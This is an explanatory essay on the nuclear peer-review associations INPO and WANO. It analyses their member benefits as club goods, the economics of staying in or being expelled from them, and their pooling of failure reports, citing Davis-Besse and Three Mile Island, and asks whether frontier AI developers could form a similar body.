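# What members gain from nuclear peer-review bodies, and whether an association of AI developers could offer the same

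## What are INPO and WANO, and why call their benefits club goods?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) are non-profit associations through which the companies that run nuclear power plants inspect and help one another. INPO is the American industry's own body, founded in 1979, and WANO is its worldwide counterpart, founded in 1989. Neither is a regulator; in the United States, a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulates nuclear plants. Unlike ordinary trade associations, INPO and WANO do not promote their industry to the public or to legislators.

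INPO and WANO are best known for peer reviews, in which a team largely from other operators visits a plant and measures its work against standards of excellence. Those standards often go beyond what the law requires, as INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains, and the industry helps write them. A review takes up a plant's time and can embarrass its managers. But members also get things a company would struggle to produce alone, such as reports of failures at other plants and help from experts who have seen the same problem elsewhere.

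People outside nuclear power may want to know how far those benefits explain why members stay and why they get better at running plants. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI developers) might set up a similar association, which would need to give them a reason to stay when a review went badly.

### Two accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down, and American utilities set up INPO within the year. Sources differ on whether the utilities acted before or after the Kemeny Commission, which the Carter administration had appointed to investigate the accident, made its recommendations. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), the utilities acted without federal direction, and the commission then endorsed INPO, which it thought could be suitable for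 setting standards and evaluating plants. According to INPO's *Member Services*, INPO was formally founded in December 1979 in response to the commission's recommendations. Both are probably right, with the utilities planning INPO before the commission's report and formally founding it afterward. In neither account did a federal agency order anyone to join.

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators elsewhere concluded that an accident at one plant hurt every other plant, whatever the country or reactor design, and that no company could attend only to its own safety. They formed WANO in response and held its inaugural meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989. According to WANO's *Our History*, the association now has more than 125 members, who run more than 460 reactors.

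### Who belongs

INPO reports that every organisation licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it without a break. It had 27 member companies in 2007 and 22 by mid-2025, though one company may run many plants.

A newer member is TerraPower, a reactor developer that Bill Gates helped to found. It joined in July 2026, the first maker of an advanced reactor to do so. TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026) ties the membership to Kemmerer Unit 1, a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming on which construction began only in April and which the company expects to finish in 2030. So at least one company has wanted to be inside INPO years before it had a working reactor for anybody to review. (The statement talks of safety and community and names no particular benefit, so it is weak evidence of what TerraPower hopes to get.)

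Some organisations take part in INPO without being full members. Companies that own a share of a plant can be associate members, and suppliers and foreign operators take part in some of the programmes. In 2007 these participants included 18 supplier companies and foreign operators from 12 countries or provinces.

Any owner or operator of a nuclear power plant or fuel reprocessing facility can join WANO. According to WANO's *Who are our members*, membership is voluntary, but each member must affiliate with at least one regional centre. The centres are in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. An operator can vote for itself or let another member represent it, and INPO represents all American operators. INPO also runs the Atlanta centre, so an American plant presumably deals with both associations through many of the same people.

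Members can change centres without leaving the association. In Gallier's (2026) interview, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, an INPO executive vice president said that several utilities had moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris centre because of the war between Russia and Ukraine.

### Who governs and who pays

INPO's members control it. They elect its board every year, and the 2007 board consisted of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member utilities. The board chooses INPO's own chief executive and approves the dues. The inspected companies therefore choose who leads their inspectors, and they might be expected to choose someone lenient.

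INPO has an Advisory Council of 9 to 15 people, mostly from outside the nuclear industry, but it can only advise. The directors' interest in one another's plants is supposed to be the stronger safeguard, since each director would suffer from an accident at another's plant. Jeff Place, the executive Gallier interviewed, said the utility chiefs on the board "expect us to be demanding of their performance". He was describing his own employers, so I would not rely on the remark as evidence of how they behave.

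WANO spreads control across its regions. WANO's *Governance and Structure* describes a Governing Board with three members from each regional centre, plus a chairman, a president and a chief executive. Each region's three members are the chairman of its regional board, someone that board nominates, and the chief executive of the region's largest member, so large operators are guaranteed a say in WANO's governance.

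Members pay for nearly all of this. INPO's 2007 budget was $81.6 million, mostly from dues. That comes to about $3 million per member on average, though each member's dues depended on how many plant sites and reactor units it had. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations* show revenue of $118.4 million and expenses of $113.1 million for 2024. They list about 95% of the revenue as "contributions", which presumably includes the dues.

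INPO has not grown much, if at all. Its expenses in 2024 were about 39% above its 2007 budget, while US consumer prices rose by roughly 50% over the same period. Its revenue stayed between about $104 million and $118 million a year from 2013 to 2024. In 2023 it spent $20.7 million more than it took in.

INPO's head count has hardly changed since 2007, when it had about 300 permanent staff and about 60 people on loan. Gallier gave the same figures in January 2026. In 2007 the people on loan made up around a third of the technical staff and typically stayed for 18 to 24 months. Other peers join review teams for short visits, and more than 600 did so in 2006. Members therefore contribute staff time as well as dues, since a utility that sends an engineer to review another plant has to do without that engineer in the meantime.

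### The exchange

Besides contributing money and people, a member of INPO must let evaluation teams in and act on the weaknesses they find. It must keep its training programmes accredited by the National Nuclear Accrediting Board. When something goes wrong at one of its plants, it must promptly send INPO a detailed report. Members may not share INPO's evaluation reports with anyone outside the company, and INPO expects them not to use its information for commercial advantage. They also avoid bringing INPO or its documents into lawsuits.

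In return INPO runs what it calls four cornerstone programmes:

- Evaluation. A team visits the plant and INPO gives the member a written report with an overall numerical score. Where the team finds a serious enough gap, it records the gap and its causes as an "area for improvement", and INPO later checks whether the plant has closed it.
- Training and accreditation. INPO runs courses for everyone from first-line supervisors to company directors, and works with the board that accredits the plants' own training.
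- Event analysis. INPO collects reports of failures and near misses, looks for patterns and tells the other plants what to do about them.
- Assistance. Experts come to a plant to help with a particular problem.

WANO offers much the same. It lists a members-only archive, information about events at other plants, peer reviews, courses, and visits by experts, which it calls member support missions. WANO carried out its first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. Since the Fukushima accident of 2011, it has moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two, according to its *Peer Review*.

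INPO's board has approved a procedure for dealing with a member that takes the benefits and ignores the duties. INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the member's chief executive, then if necessary with the member's board of directors. If the company still does not respond, INPO can suspend it. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

INPO expected that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. Many members buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer, and have authorised INPO to show the insurer their evaluation reports. Insurance, INPO's ratings, federal regulation and the fear of an accident that would discredit every operator help keep members in the association, so its benefits don't fully explain why they stay.

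### Rival and excludable goods

Economists sort goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. It is excludable if its supplier can keep out people who have not paid or do not belong. The two properties are independent, so there are four kinds of good, and the nuclear industry has examples of all of them.

- A fuel assembly is a private good, both rival and excludable. The reactor that burns it uses it up, and the manufacturer need not deliver one to a customer who will not pay.
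- The Kemeny Commission's published report on Three Mile Island is a public good, neither rival nor excludable. Anyone can read it, and a thousand readers leave as much of it as one.
- Cool river water comes close to a common-pool good, which is rival but hard to fence off. Each plant that draws on a river for cooling leaves the water a little warmer for the plants downstream, and without a system of permits nobody can stop it.
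- An event report on INPO's secure website is a club good: many members can use it at once, and INPO can keep outsiders from it.

The theory behind the last of these comes from the economist James Buchanan's 1965 paper "An Economic Theory of Clubs". Economists had mostly worked with two extremes, purely private and purely public goods. Buchanan pointed out that many goods lie in between, and asked how many people should share them. At a swimming pool club, for example, a new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club should keep growing until the loss from crowding cancels the saving.

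A simplified version of the condition fits on one line. Suppose that N identical members split a fixed cost C evenly, and that each gets a benefit b(N), which depends on how many are sharing. A member's net gain is then

b(N) − C/N

One more member cuts everyone's dues by about C/N². Existing members gain from a newcomer as long as that saving exceeds the reduction in b(N) from crowding, and the best club size is where −b′(N) = C/N².

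INPO's figures for 2007 give a feel for the sizes involved. If its 27 members had split the $81.6 million evenly, each would have paid about $3.02 million. With a 28th member each would have paid about $2.91 million, a saving of some $108,000. On these assumptions the 27 should have welcomed a newcomer unless it took more than $108,000 worth of INPO's attention away from each of them. (The assumptions are generous. Dues are not equal, and another utility means more plants to visit, so the budget would not really have stood still.)

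Unlike a new member of a swimming pool, a new operator has failures of its own to report, and every other member can learn from them. For event reports, then, b(N) probably rises with N, and there is no size at which the club should stop admitting members. This may be partly why INPO and WANO try to include every operator, whereas a golf club has a waiting list. Another reason is the fear that an accident at one operator would harm all the others.

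### Sorting the benefits

Put through the two tests, the benefits of membership do not all come out as club goods.

| Benefit | Does one member's use leave less for the others? | Can the association keep outsiders away from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event reports and guides to good practice | Barely | Yes, though the contents can leak |
| Comparative performance data | Barely | Yes |
| Peer review | Yes: a team at one plant is not at another | Yes |
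| Support mission | Yes, fully | Yes |
| Loaned employee | Yes, fully | Yes |
| Accreditation of training | Partly: the board's time is limited, its approvals are not | In principle |
| Good standing | No, unless people read it as a ranking | Yes |
| A lower risk of an accident somewhere in the industry | No | No |

An event report is the clearest example of a benefit that members can share without using it up. Investigating a failure and writing it up costs money, but once the report is on the website, a twentieth company can read it without leaving less for the other nineteen. Similarly, a utility can use comparative data to judge its reactors against one another and against the rest of the industry without making the data less useful to anyone else.

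By contrast, an expert who spends a week at a plant in Illinois cannot spend that week at one in South Africa. The visit by itself is therefore a private good, even though a club provides it. The members share the group of experts on call, much as households in a town share a fire brigade. Every member benefits from having the experts available, as long as too many members don't need them at once, so crowding matters here as it does in Buchanan's swimming pool.

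It also matters which members draw on the pool. INPO sorts plants into four categories by how closely it needs to engage with them. Place told Gallier that just under 70% were in the category needing the least engagement, and that INPO wanted to reach 90% by 2030. The rest presumably take up much more than 30% of the experts' time.

The way the two associations charge for their services fits this division fairly well, whether or not anyone designed it so. A member of WANO pays one fee to the London office, for basic membership and access to the website, and another to its regional centre for the centre's services. The London fee buys mostly things that are not rival, and the regional fee pays for people's time. INPO charges by site and unit, so a company with more plants to review pays more, though it gets no more out of reading an event report than its neighbour does. (It may get more out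 of acting on the report, having more plants to apply it to.)

In practice, exclusion is less complete than the table shows. Suppliers take part in INPO's exchange of experience without being full members. INPO gives the NRC copies of selected general documents. Engineers change jobs and take what they learned with them. Some of the benefit therefore reaches nonmembers, which economists call a spillover.

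The last row of the table is all spillover. Place said that INPO helps WANO's members abroad largely to reduce the risk that poor performance somewhere in the world will affect the plants for which INPO is responsible. If the work succeeds, any operator would be safer from the consequences of somebody else's accident, even an operator that had never joined, paid dues or lent an engineer. This may well be the most valuable thing the two associations produce, and no operator would lose all of it by leaving.

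## When does a benefit make leaving or expulsion costly?

An operator that left INPO would keep what it had already learned, and it could hire consultants to do some of what INPO's experts do. It would therefore lose less than the full value of what it gets from INPO, perhaps much less.

### The condition for staying

A rough calculation needs four quantities:

- a is what the benefits of membership are worth to the company each year.
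- s is the spillover share, the fraction of those benefits that would reach the company even if it did not belong.
- o is the yearly value of the substitutes it could buy outside, after paying for them.
- c is the yearly cost of dues, staff time and compliance with the association's rules.

A member's net gain is a − c. Outside, the company would get sa for nothing and could add o. It does better to stay if a − c is greater than sa + o, which rearranges to

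a(1 − s) − o > c

The exclusion loss is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. It limits what the association can demand, because a member that would lose $3 million a year by leaving will not accept more than $3 million a year in extra burdens.

In an invented example, a is $20 million, s is 0.3, o is $4 million and c is $7 million. Outsiders get $6 million of the benefits free, which leaves $14 million that only members get. The company could replace $4 million of that, and membership costs it $7 million, so its exclusion loss is $3 million. Managers who looked only at the $20 million would badly overestimate the association's hold over the company.

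If half the benefits spill over to nonmembers, so that s is 0.5, the members-only part falls to $10 million. The company is then $1 million a year better off outside, even though the benefits are as good as before. In this example, the company is indifferent when s is 0.45.

Substitutes include whatever a company could do for itself. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, make this point about ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how companies manage their effects on the environment. A factory that cuts its pollution may also cut its production costs, but it could do that without joining anything, so the saving cannot explain why it joins. Similarly, a utility that became safer by following INPO's advice would keep some of that safety after leaving if it could continue the same practices alone.

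### Raising the standards

Stricter rules increase c. The company in the example will accept an extra $2 million a year in compliance costs but not an extra $4 million, unless the stricter rules also make membership worth more, as they might if insurers trusted members more as a result.

| Invented case ($ million a year) | a(1 − s) | o | c | Exclusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
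| Half the benefits spill over | 10 | 4 | 7 | −1 |
| Stricter rules cost 2 more | 14 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Stricter rules cost 4 more | 14 | 4 | 11 | −1 |
| Stricter rules cost 4 more and add 6 to a | 18.2 | 4 | 11 | 3.2 |

With a spillover share of 0.3, outsiders also receive 30% of any new benefit, so each extra dollar of cost must produce $1.43 of extra benefit to keep the exclusion loss unchanged.

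In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash treat the tension between attracting members and upholding standards as inherent in all clubs. They studied environmental programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, some of which offered companies relief from burdensome regulation. They found that the most generous programmes tended to have the fewest members, and looked to the programmes' design for an explanation. A natural reading is that the agency asked more of companies where it offered more, so that c rose along with a.

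### Selective incentives

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest is often not enough to hold an association together. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and each member enjoys the result whether or not it contributed. A rational member therefore leaves the work to the others, even if everybody agrees on the goal. To get contributions, the group needs what Olson called selective incentives, rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member does its part.

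Olson also set a minimum size for these private benefits. If an association attracts members with a private benefit and uses their dues for a common cause, the benefit's value must exceed its cost by more than those dues. This is close to the condition for staying, but it leaves out the common cause because nonmembers benefit from that too.

In Olson's account of the American Medical Association, doctors relied on their medical societies for help against malpractice suits. One doctor, who had founded a cooperative hospital, lost his membership and with it the chance to have other doctors testify for him. He also lost his insurance, much as INPO expected a suspended utility would. By the time Olson wrote, nonmembers could usually get malpractice insurance, though apparently at higher rates, so o had risen and expulsion had become less frightening.

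Doctors also wanted the association's journal. In a Michigan survey, 89% of doctors received it, and fewer than 30% read any medical literature besides it and the state societies' journals. University professors had no comparable reason to join their own association, because separate learned societies published the journals and ran the conferences. Olson thought professors would probably be as well organised as doctors if one body did all of this. An association of AI developers would face the same problem as the professors' association if its members could get incident data from one organisation and security help from another.

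Still, neither INPO's 22 members nor the frontier AI developers are a large group in Olson's sense. He called a group "intermediate" if no member gains enough to provide the common good alone, but the members are few enough to notice who is helping. In such a group, one company's departure might lead others to do less, and the company that left would then lose some of the common protection. Treating a lower risk of accidents as pure spillover is therefore a slight exaggeration.

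Olson did not expect this to be enough, however. He thought small groups usually put in less effort than would be best for the group. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. One careless developer could devastate the whole industry, but its competitors would suffer most of the damage, so each developer has a strong incentive to cut corners.

### Joining, staying and complying

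Companies can also form clubs that mainly produce a public benefit. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applies Buchanan's theory to voluntary environmental programmes, whose members agree to do more for the environment than the law requires. The public gets cleaner air or water, and the members get a reputation that nonmembers cannot claim. The main burden on members is changing how they work, and fees are a small part of it.

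Potoski and Prakash separate attracting members from preventing shirking, which means joining for the reputation and then ignoring the rules. A larger benefit helps with recruitment but may also attract shirkers, who get the benefit without doing everything the rules require. A company therefore decides whether to join, whether to follow the rules and whether to stay, and the condition for staying covers only the last of these.

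A new member may have to spend money once to join. Setting up an ISO 14001 management system and having an outsider audit it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, according to figures cited in Potoski and Prakash's 2005 study. If the company in the example has to spend $6 million before it can join, it needs two years of its $3 million annual surplus to earn that back (ignoring interest).

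Once the company has spent the $6 million, it cannot get the money back by leaving. The association could then add demands costing almost $3 million a year without driving the company out, and the company would never recover its outlay. A company that foresees this may refuse to join, so a large exclusion loss can make recruitment harder.

Potoski and Prakash suggest that a club's sponsors can reassure recruits by making its rules hard to change. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes ISO 14001, approves a standard only if two-thirds of the members that helped draft it and three-quarters of all members voting are in favor. INPO's elected board similarly protects members from demands that most of them would reject.

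A company deciding whether to stay weighs the yearly benefits against the yearly costs, as above, but its managers may misjudge the sum. For example, investors may punish a company for being outside a programme without rewarding it for being inside. The avoided punishment belongs in *a*, but Potoski and Prakash note that managers may find it hard to justify membership on those grounds. Only the dues appear in each year's budget.

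**Complying.** A company may be glad to belong and still cheat. van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, worked out when it would. In their model the club has a fixed chance, q, of catching a cheating member at the start of each year, and it expels for ever any member it catches. Write L for the yearly exclusion loss of an honest member, k for the compliance costs that a cheat avoids each year, and r for the rate at which the company discounts the future. Their condition for honesty is then

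L ≥ k × (1 − q)/q × r/(1 + r)

The second factor is the chance of getting away with it. The last factor converts one year's saving into an equivalent yearly sum, so that it can be compared with a permanent loss.

Suppose compliance makes up $5 million of the invented company's $7 million in costs, and the company discounts the future at 10% a year. If it has a 25% chance of being caught cheating, an exclusion loss of about $1.4 million is enough to make it comply. Exclusion would lose it $3 million, so it complies. With a 10% chance of being caught, the loss would have to be about $4.1 million, so it cheats. It complies only if the chance of being caught is at least about 13%.

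How steeply a company discounts the future matters as much as its chance of being caught. At a discount rate of 50%, exclusion would have to cost the company $5 million to keep it honest, even with a 25% chance of being caught. An AI developer that expected the next two years to decide who won its market might well discount the future that steeply, and the threat of losing benefits in later years would then do little to restrain it.

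All this assumes that members break rules because they benefit from it. Potoski and Prakash give two other accounts of shirking. In the first, companies comply because they absorb their industry's norms, and the remedy for shirking is social pressure. In the second, some members don't know how to comply. Threatening such a plant is unlikely to help much, but a visit from experts might.

### Would the association really expel anyone?

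Expelling a member hurts those who remain. On an even split of INPO's 2007 budget, losing one member would have cost each of the others about $116,000 a year. They would also have stopped receiving its reports of failures. Worst of all, the expelled company's reactors would have gone on running, with less help to avoid an accident. (Withholding help from a dangerous AI developer could harm people who belong to no association at all.)

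Members know this, so they may doubt the threat of expulsion. Van 't Veld and Kotchen observe that a club will be tempted to renegotiate a punishment once it has caught somebody, and may need to commit itself in advance, perhaps by handing enforcement to an outside auditor. In the invented example, a 25% chance of detection keeps the company honest only if expulsion reliably follows. If the association follows through only half the time, the chance of expulsion falls to 12.5%, and the company cheats.

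Milder penalties are more credible. Van 't Veld and Kotchen, citing work by Lenox and Nash, warn that expulsion may be a voluntary club's only punishment, since members can leave to escape any other. That seems too strong where members would lose a lot by leaving. A member that would lose $3 million a year by leaving should accept extra inspections that cost it $1 million.

INPO had not suspended any utility as of 2007. The threat may have been so serious that no utility risked suspension, or INPO might have backed down if one had.

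It also matters whether outsiders would hear of an expulsion. In van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, customers who cannot see expulsions refuse to trust any club that is open to all and inspects imperfectly, because they expect it to fill with cheats. They have more reason to trust a club whose expulsions they can see. This result concerns reputation and doesn't apply directly to benefits such as event reports, but it suggests that an association could keep its inspection reports secret and still gain by announcing which members it had expelled.

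### Rival clubs

An expelled company can join or start another association, which raises o in the condition for staying. If a rival association offered the invented company $8 million a year after dues, in place of the $4 million from substitutes, the company would be $1 million better off leaving voluntarily.

Forestry companies faced such a choice. Environmental groups sponsored the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies forests that meet its rules, and the American forest and paper industry responded with its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. Environmental groups condemned this programme. According to Potoski and Prakash, the industry then tightened its standards, though not enough to satisfy the critics. So a rival club can let companies avoid strict rules, but outside pressure can make the rival stricter.

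A rival body's appeal depends on what members want from it. It could offer a label with little more than a sponsor and some publicity, but to run a system for sharing failure reports it would need companies with failures to report. An operator expelled alone would have nobody to exchange reports with. Several large operators leaving together might do fairly well, and the members who stayed would no longer receive their reports.

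### Holding members without making them safer

A benefit can keep a company in an association without changing how the company behaves. Olson noticed that members with a strong enough private reason to belong will stay even if they disagree with the association's policies or its leaders are corrupt and self-serving. A safety association that offered cheap insurance to all members, regardless of their safety records, could have full membership without affecting safety.

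Something like this may have happened in the American chemical industry. Its trade association requires members to take part in Responsible Care, a programme meant to prevent accidents and pollution, so the association's other services gave companies reasons to stay. Yet Potoski and Prakash list the programme among the notable failures, based on a 2000 study by King and Lenox that found no discernible effect on members' environmental performance.

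ISO 14001 seems to have done better. In a 2005 study, Potoski and Prakash compared nearly 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and estimated that the certified ones complied with the law better than they would have without joining. They accounted for each facility's past record and for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to join. They suspect that outside audits deterred deliberate violations and that the management system caught violations caused by ignorance, but they had no direct evidence of either.

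If they are right about the audits, it matters a lot which benefits depend on passing an inspection. The utilities' collective insurer sees many of INPO's evaluation reports and can treat a badly run plant differently from a good one. But a member can read the same event reports on INPO's website however it did in its last evaluation, unless INPO suspends it.

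## How does pooling reports of failures help an operator?

Nuclear plants exchange reports, known in the industry as "operating experience", on both failures and good practices. Before 1979, American plants had no dependable way to share these lessons, and the operators at Three Mile Island repeated a mistake that operators in Ohio had already made.

### The warning before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. The emergency pumps started, as they should have. But one instrument made it look as if the system had too much water, so the operators turned the pumps down. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open, and they blocked the line. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the mistake did no serious harm.

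Eighteen months later, the corresponding valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which also had a reactor from Babcock & Wilcox. The operators misread the same instrument and cut back the same pumps. Much of the fuel melted because the reactor had been close to full power and the operators took more than two hours to block the line.

The Kemeny Commission's report on the accident tells what had become of the earlier event. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memorandum warning that the Ohio operators' mistake could lead to a very serious accident in other circumstances. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, and it sent none. Somebody had therefore noticed the problem and drawn the right conclusion, but no organisation had the job of getting that conclusion to every control room and checking that the operators had understood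 it. (They might have ignored a warning, of course, but they never got one.)

### Why a bigger pool helps

Serious accidents usually have precursors, smaller failures that could have led to something worse. Suppose a certain precursor happens on average once in every 500 years of running a reactor. If n reactors run for t years, the expected number of occurrences is nt/500 and, if the occurrences are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−nt/500).

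An operator with two reactors accumulates 20 reactor-years in a decade, so it has about a 4% chance of seeing the precursor. The other rows of this table show the same calculation for larger pools. The figure of 95 American reactors comes from *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, and includes one reactor that has yet to restart.

| Reactors | Reactor-years in ten years | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
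|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a small operator) | 20 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 50 (a very large operator) | 500 | 1 | 63% |
| 95 (the United States) | 950 | 1.9 | 85% |
| 440 (a worldwide pool) | 4,400 | 8.8 | Over 99.9% |

If every reactor in the worldwide pool is equally likely to have the precursor first, the small operator has a 1 in 220 chance of discovering it first. In the other 219 cases, it could get the warning from another operator. The operator with 50 reactors would discover the precursor first about one time in nine, so it depends less on other operators' warnings and gives them more of its own. But it can use each warning it does receive to protect 50 reactors.

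These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of pooling, because reactors differ. If only a quarter of the 440 contain the part that fails, the relevant pool is 110 reactors, and the expected number of occurrences in ten years falls to 2.2. Plants that bought the same faulty part may also have trouble with it at about the same time, which would leave little time for a warning to help.

Pooling can also reveal a trend that no single plant could see. According to INPO, the number of main generator failures that cut production or prolonged an outage doubled at American plants between 1999 and 2003. Unplanned shutdowns from generator problems rose from an average of two a year to about five. With roughly 100 reactors in the country, a typical reactor went from one such shutdown every 50 years to one every 20, a change its engineers could hardly have noticed from their own records. In 2004, INPO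 began sending teams to review generator maintenance at the stations.

### One event, step by step

INPO has described how a station found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator. These generators power a plant's safety equipment if grid power fails, and the scoring could have disabled one. Other stations read the report and inspected their own generators before any of them failed.

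Today the station would begin by creating a record in INPO's Industry Reporting and Information System (IRIS). The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) describes the current procedure in a part that INPO wrote. For the most urgent events, the station must share a tentative record within six INPO business days of discovery. For the next grade it has 30 days, or until ten days after the end of the month, and for ordinary events it has 90 days to produce a complete and final record. Other members can read the record in IRIS without waiting for INPO to publish anything.

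INPO's staff then screen the event, tag it and analyse its significance. They do the same with events from abroad, which reach them through WANO. If an event or trend matters to enough other plants, INPO issues an INPO Event Report (IER) at one of four levels.

| Level | What the report contains | What members must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendations after significant events, a critically important issue or an adverse trend | Carry out the recommendations |
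| 2 | Recommendations on a broader area of concern that affects safety or reliability | Carry out the recommendations |
| 3 | News of an important event and its lessons | Review it and act where appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of a notable trend | Review it and act where appropriate |

A recommendation at Level 1 or 2 becomes one of INPO's standards of excellence, and INPO's teams check during plant evaluations whether the station's response has worked. One company's failure can therefore create work for every other member. In 2019, for example, INPO visited stations with recent fuel failures, published an analysis of the causes, and then used a Level 2 report to set a new standard for preventing debris from damaging fuel. In the condition for staying, such a report raises both *a* and *c*, and a station that never had the problem may notice mostly the increase in *c*.

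The names of the exchange and its notices have changed over the years. In 2007 INPO called the exchange the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN), and its most serious notice was the Significant Operating Experience Report (SOER). Significant Event Reports (SERs) and Significant Event Notifications ranked below it. The American industry then submitted more than 2,000 reports a year, or 30 to 40 per station, so a station could read at least 50 reports for each one it wrote.

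WANO uses the older names, SOER and SER, for its reports. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* explains that members are expected to implement the recommendations in an SOER, and that peer review teams evaluate what they have done. SERs are advisory, though stations should still review the lessons and act where they apply. An older description, the IAEA's *Operators*, states that a central team with people from all four regional centres writes these reports. WANO also keeps a "just-in-time" database so that a crew can read about other plants' experience right before starting a job.

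### Davis-Besse again, in 2002

Davis-Besse, the plant that had the near miss in 1977, had a worse one 25 years later. It has a pressurised-water reactor, whose cooling water contains boric acid to help control the chain reaction. Water leaked through a cracked nozzle in the reactor vessel's head (its lid), and the acid ate into the steel around the nozzle.

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing the nozzle found the damage by chance. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, it was a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went all the way through 6.63 inches of carbon steel. Only the stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to do so, still held in the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC put the lining's thickness at about three-eighths of an inch.

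The plant had shown signs of trouble for years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff had to clean the air coolers in the containment building nine times in 1999, after several years when the coolers had needed none. The deposits were reddish-brown, which FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, took to mean that the coolers themselves were corroding. The company later said staff had recognised each of the problems but had seen "no collective significance" in them.

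Boric acid corrosion was also not a new problem for the industry. INPO reported that borated water had leaked at a number of plants since the early 1980s, and that some of the leaks had corroded parts that hold in the reactor's pressure. Davis-Besse had a programme for controlling this corrosion, with rules for cleaning and inspection, but the NRC told the plant after an inspection that it had not carried out the programme effectively for years. The plant therefore had much of the knowledge it needed but failed to use it.

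INPO's response was SOER 02-4, which it published the same year. It described the corrosion and the failings in the plant's safety culture that had let it continue. The report made three recommendations, and all of them concerned how people think about safety:

- Discuss a case study of the event with every manager and supervisor in the nuclear organisation.
- Periodically assess how much the organisation respects nuclear safety.
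- Identify and resolve abnormal conditions at the plant that nobody can readily explain.

The last of these applies best to the coolers. If Davis-Besse's staff had insisted on an explanation for the rust in 1999, they might have found the leak three years earlier.

Every American nuclear station implemented the recommendations, and INPO's evaluation teams reviewed what each station had done. WANO republished the report for its own members. In 2003 INPO also began in-depth visits to check how stations controlled boric acid corrosion. By 2007 it thought performance appeared to be improving and stations were finding degradation before it caused leaks. However, this is INPO's judgement of its own work, and the NRC was also pressing plants about this corrosion.

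Plants could learn about the cavity without belonging to INPO. The NRC sent *Information Notice 2002-11* (2002) to licence holders with pressurised-water reactors on 12 March, one week after the discovery, and anybody could read it. The NRC expected the licence holders to review the findings and consider whether to act, while INPO gave its members a list of required actions and later visited to check whether they had taken them.

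Sometimes, though, the news stayed among INPO's members. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO* (1991), by the US Congress's auditors, found that about 12 times in two years the NRC did not issue its own notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. Outsiders could not read INPO's version. Spillover is therefore probably highest for spectacular events such as the one in 2002, and lowest for problems that newspapers would not cover, such as a scored cylinder. If so, an operator that left INPO would still hear about major events but would miss many of the precursors.

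### Why the reports are private

A station gains little from reading its own report, since it already knows what went wrong. Writing the report takes time and may embarrass the people involved. If journalists and opposing lawyers could read it, a careful manager might leave out the frank parts or not send it at all. INPO argues that its staff can have frank conversations at a plant only if people there trust INPO to keep what they say private and use it constructively.

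INPO's members all share event reports with one another, but INPO does not show one member the details of another's evaluation. A station can therefore warn the others about a broken pump without showing them INPO's opinion of its managers.

A lawsuit tested whether the reports could stay private once the government had copies. According to Cowen's summary of *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, INPO had been giving reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer organisation, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, and the group sued.

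A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in April 1991, but the court's order of 1991 set that judgment aside so that the full court could hear the case. On 21 August 1992 the full court sided with the NRC. According to ELR's summary of *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the court held that Exemption 4 of the Act, which covers confidential commercial information, shielded INPO's reports from disclosure. Under the court's test, information that a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to the exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

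The practical argument for the ruling is that INPO gave the NRC these reports voluntarily and could have stopped if the agency had been forced to publish them. The regulator would then have lost information without the public gaining any. But people who live near a reactor have an obvious interest in knowing how often its equipment fails, and they had no say in the arrangement.

It is hard to tell how much candour depends on secrecy, because most of the testimony comes from INPO and its members, who benefit from the secrecy. The law already requires American plants to report their more serious events publicly, so secrecy probably matters most for what they do not have to report, such as minor failures and honest accounts of why people made mistakes. Secrecy does not cover a member's unreported violations of federal regulations. If INPO learns of one, it must make sure that the NRC finds out.

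### Late and missing reports

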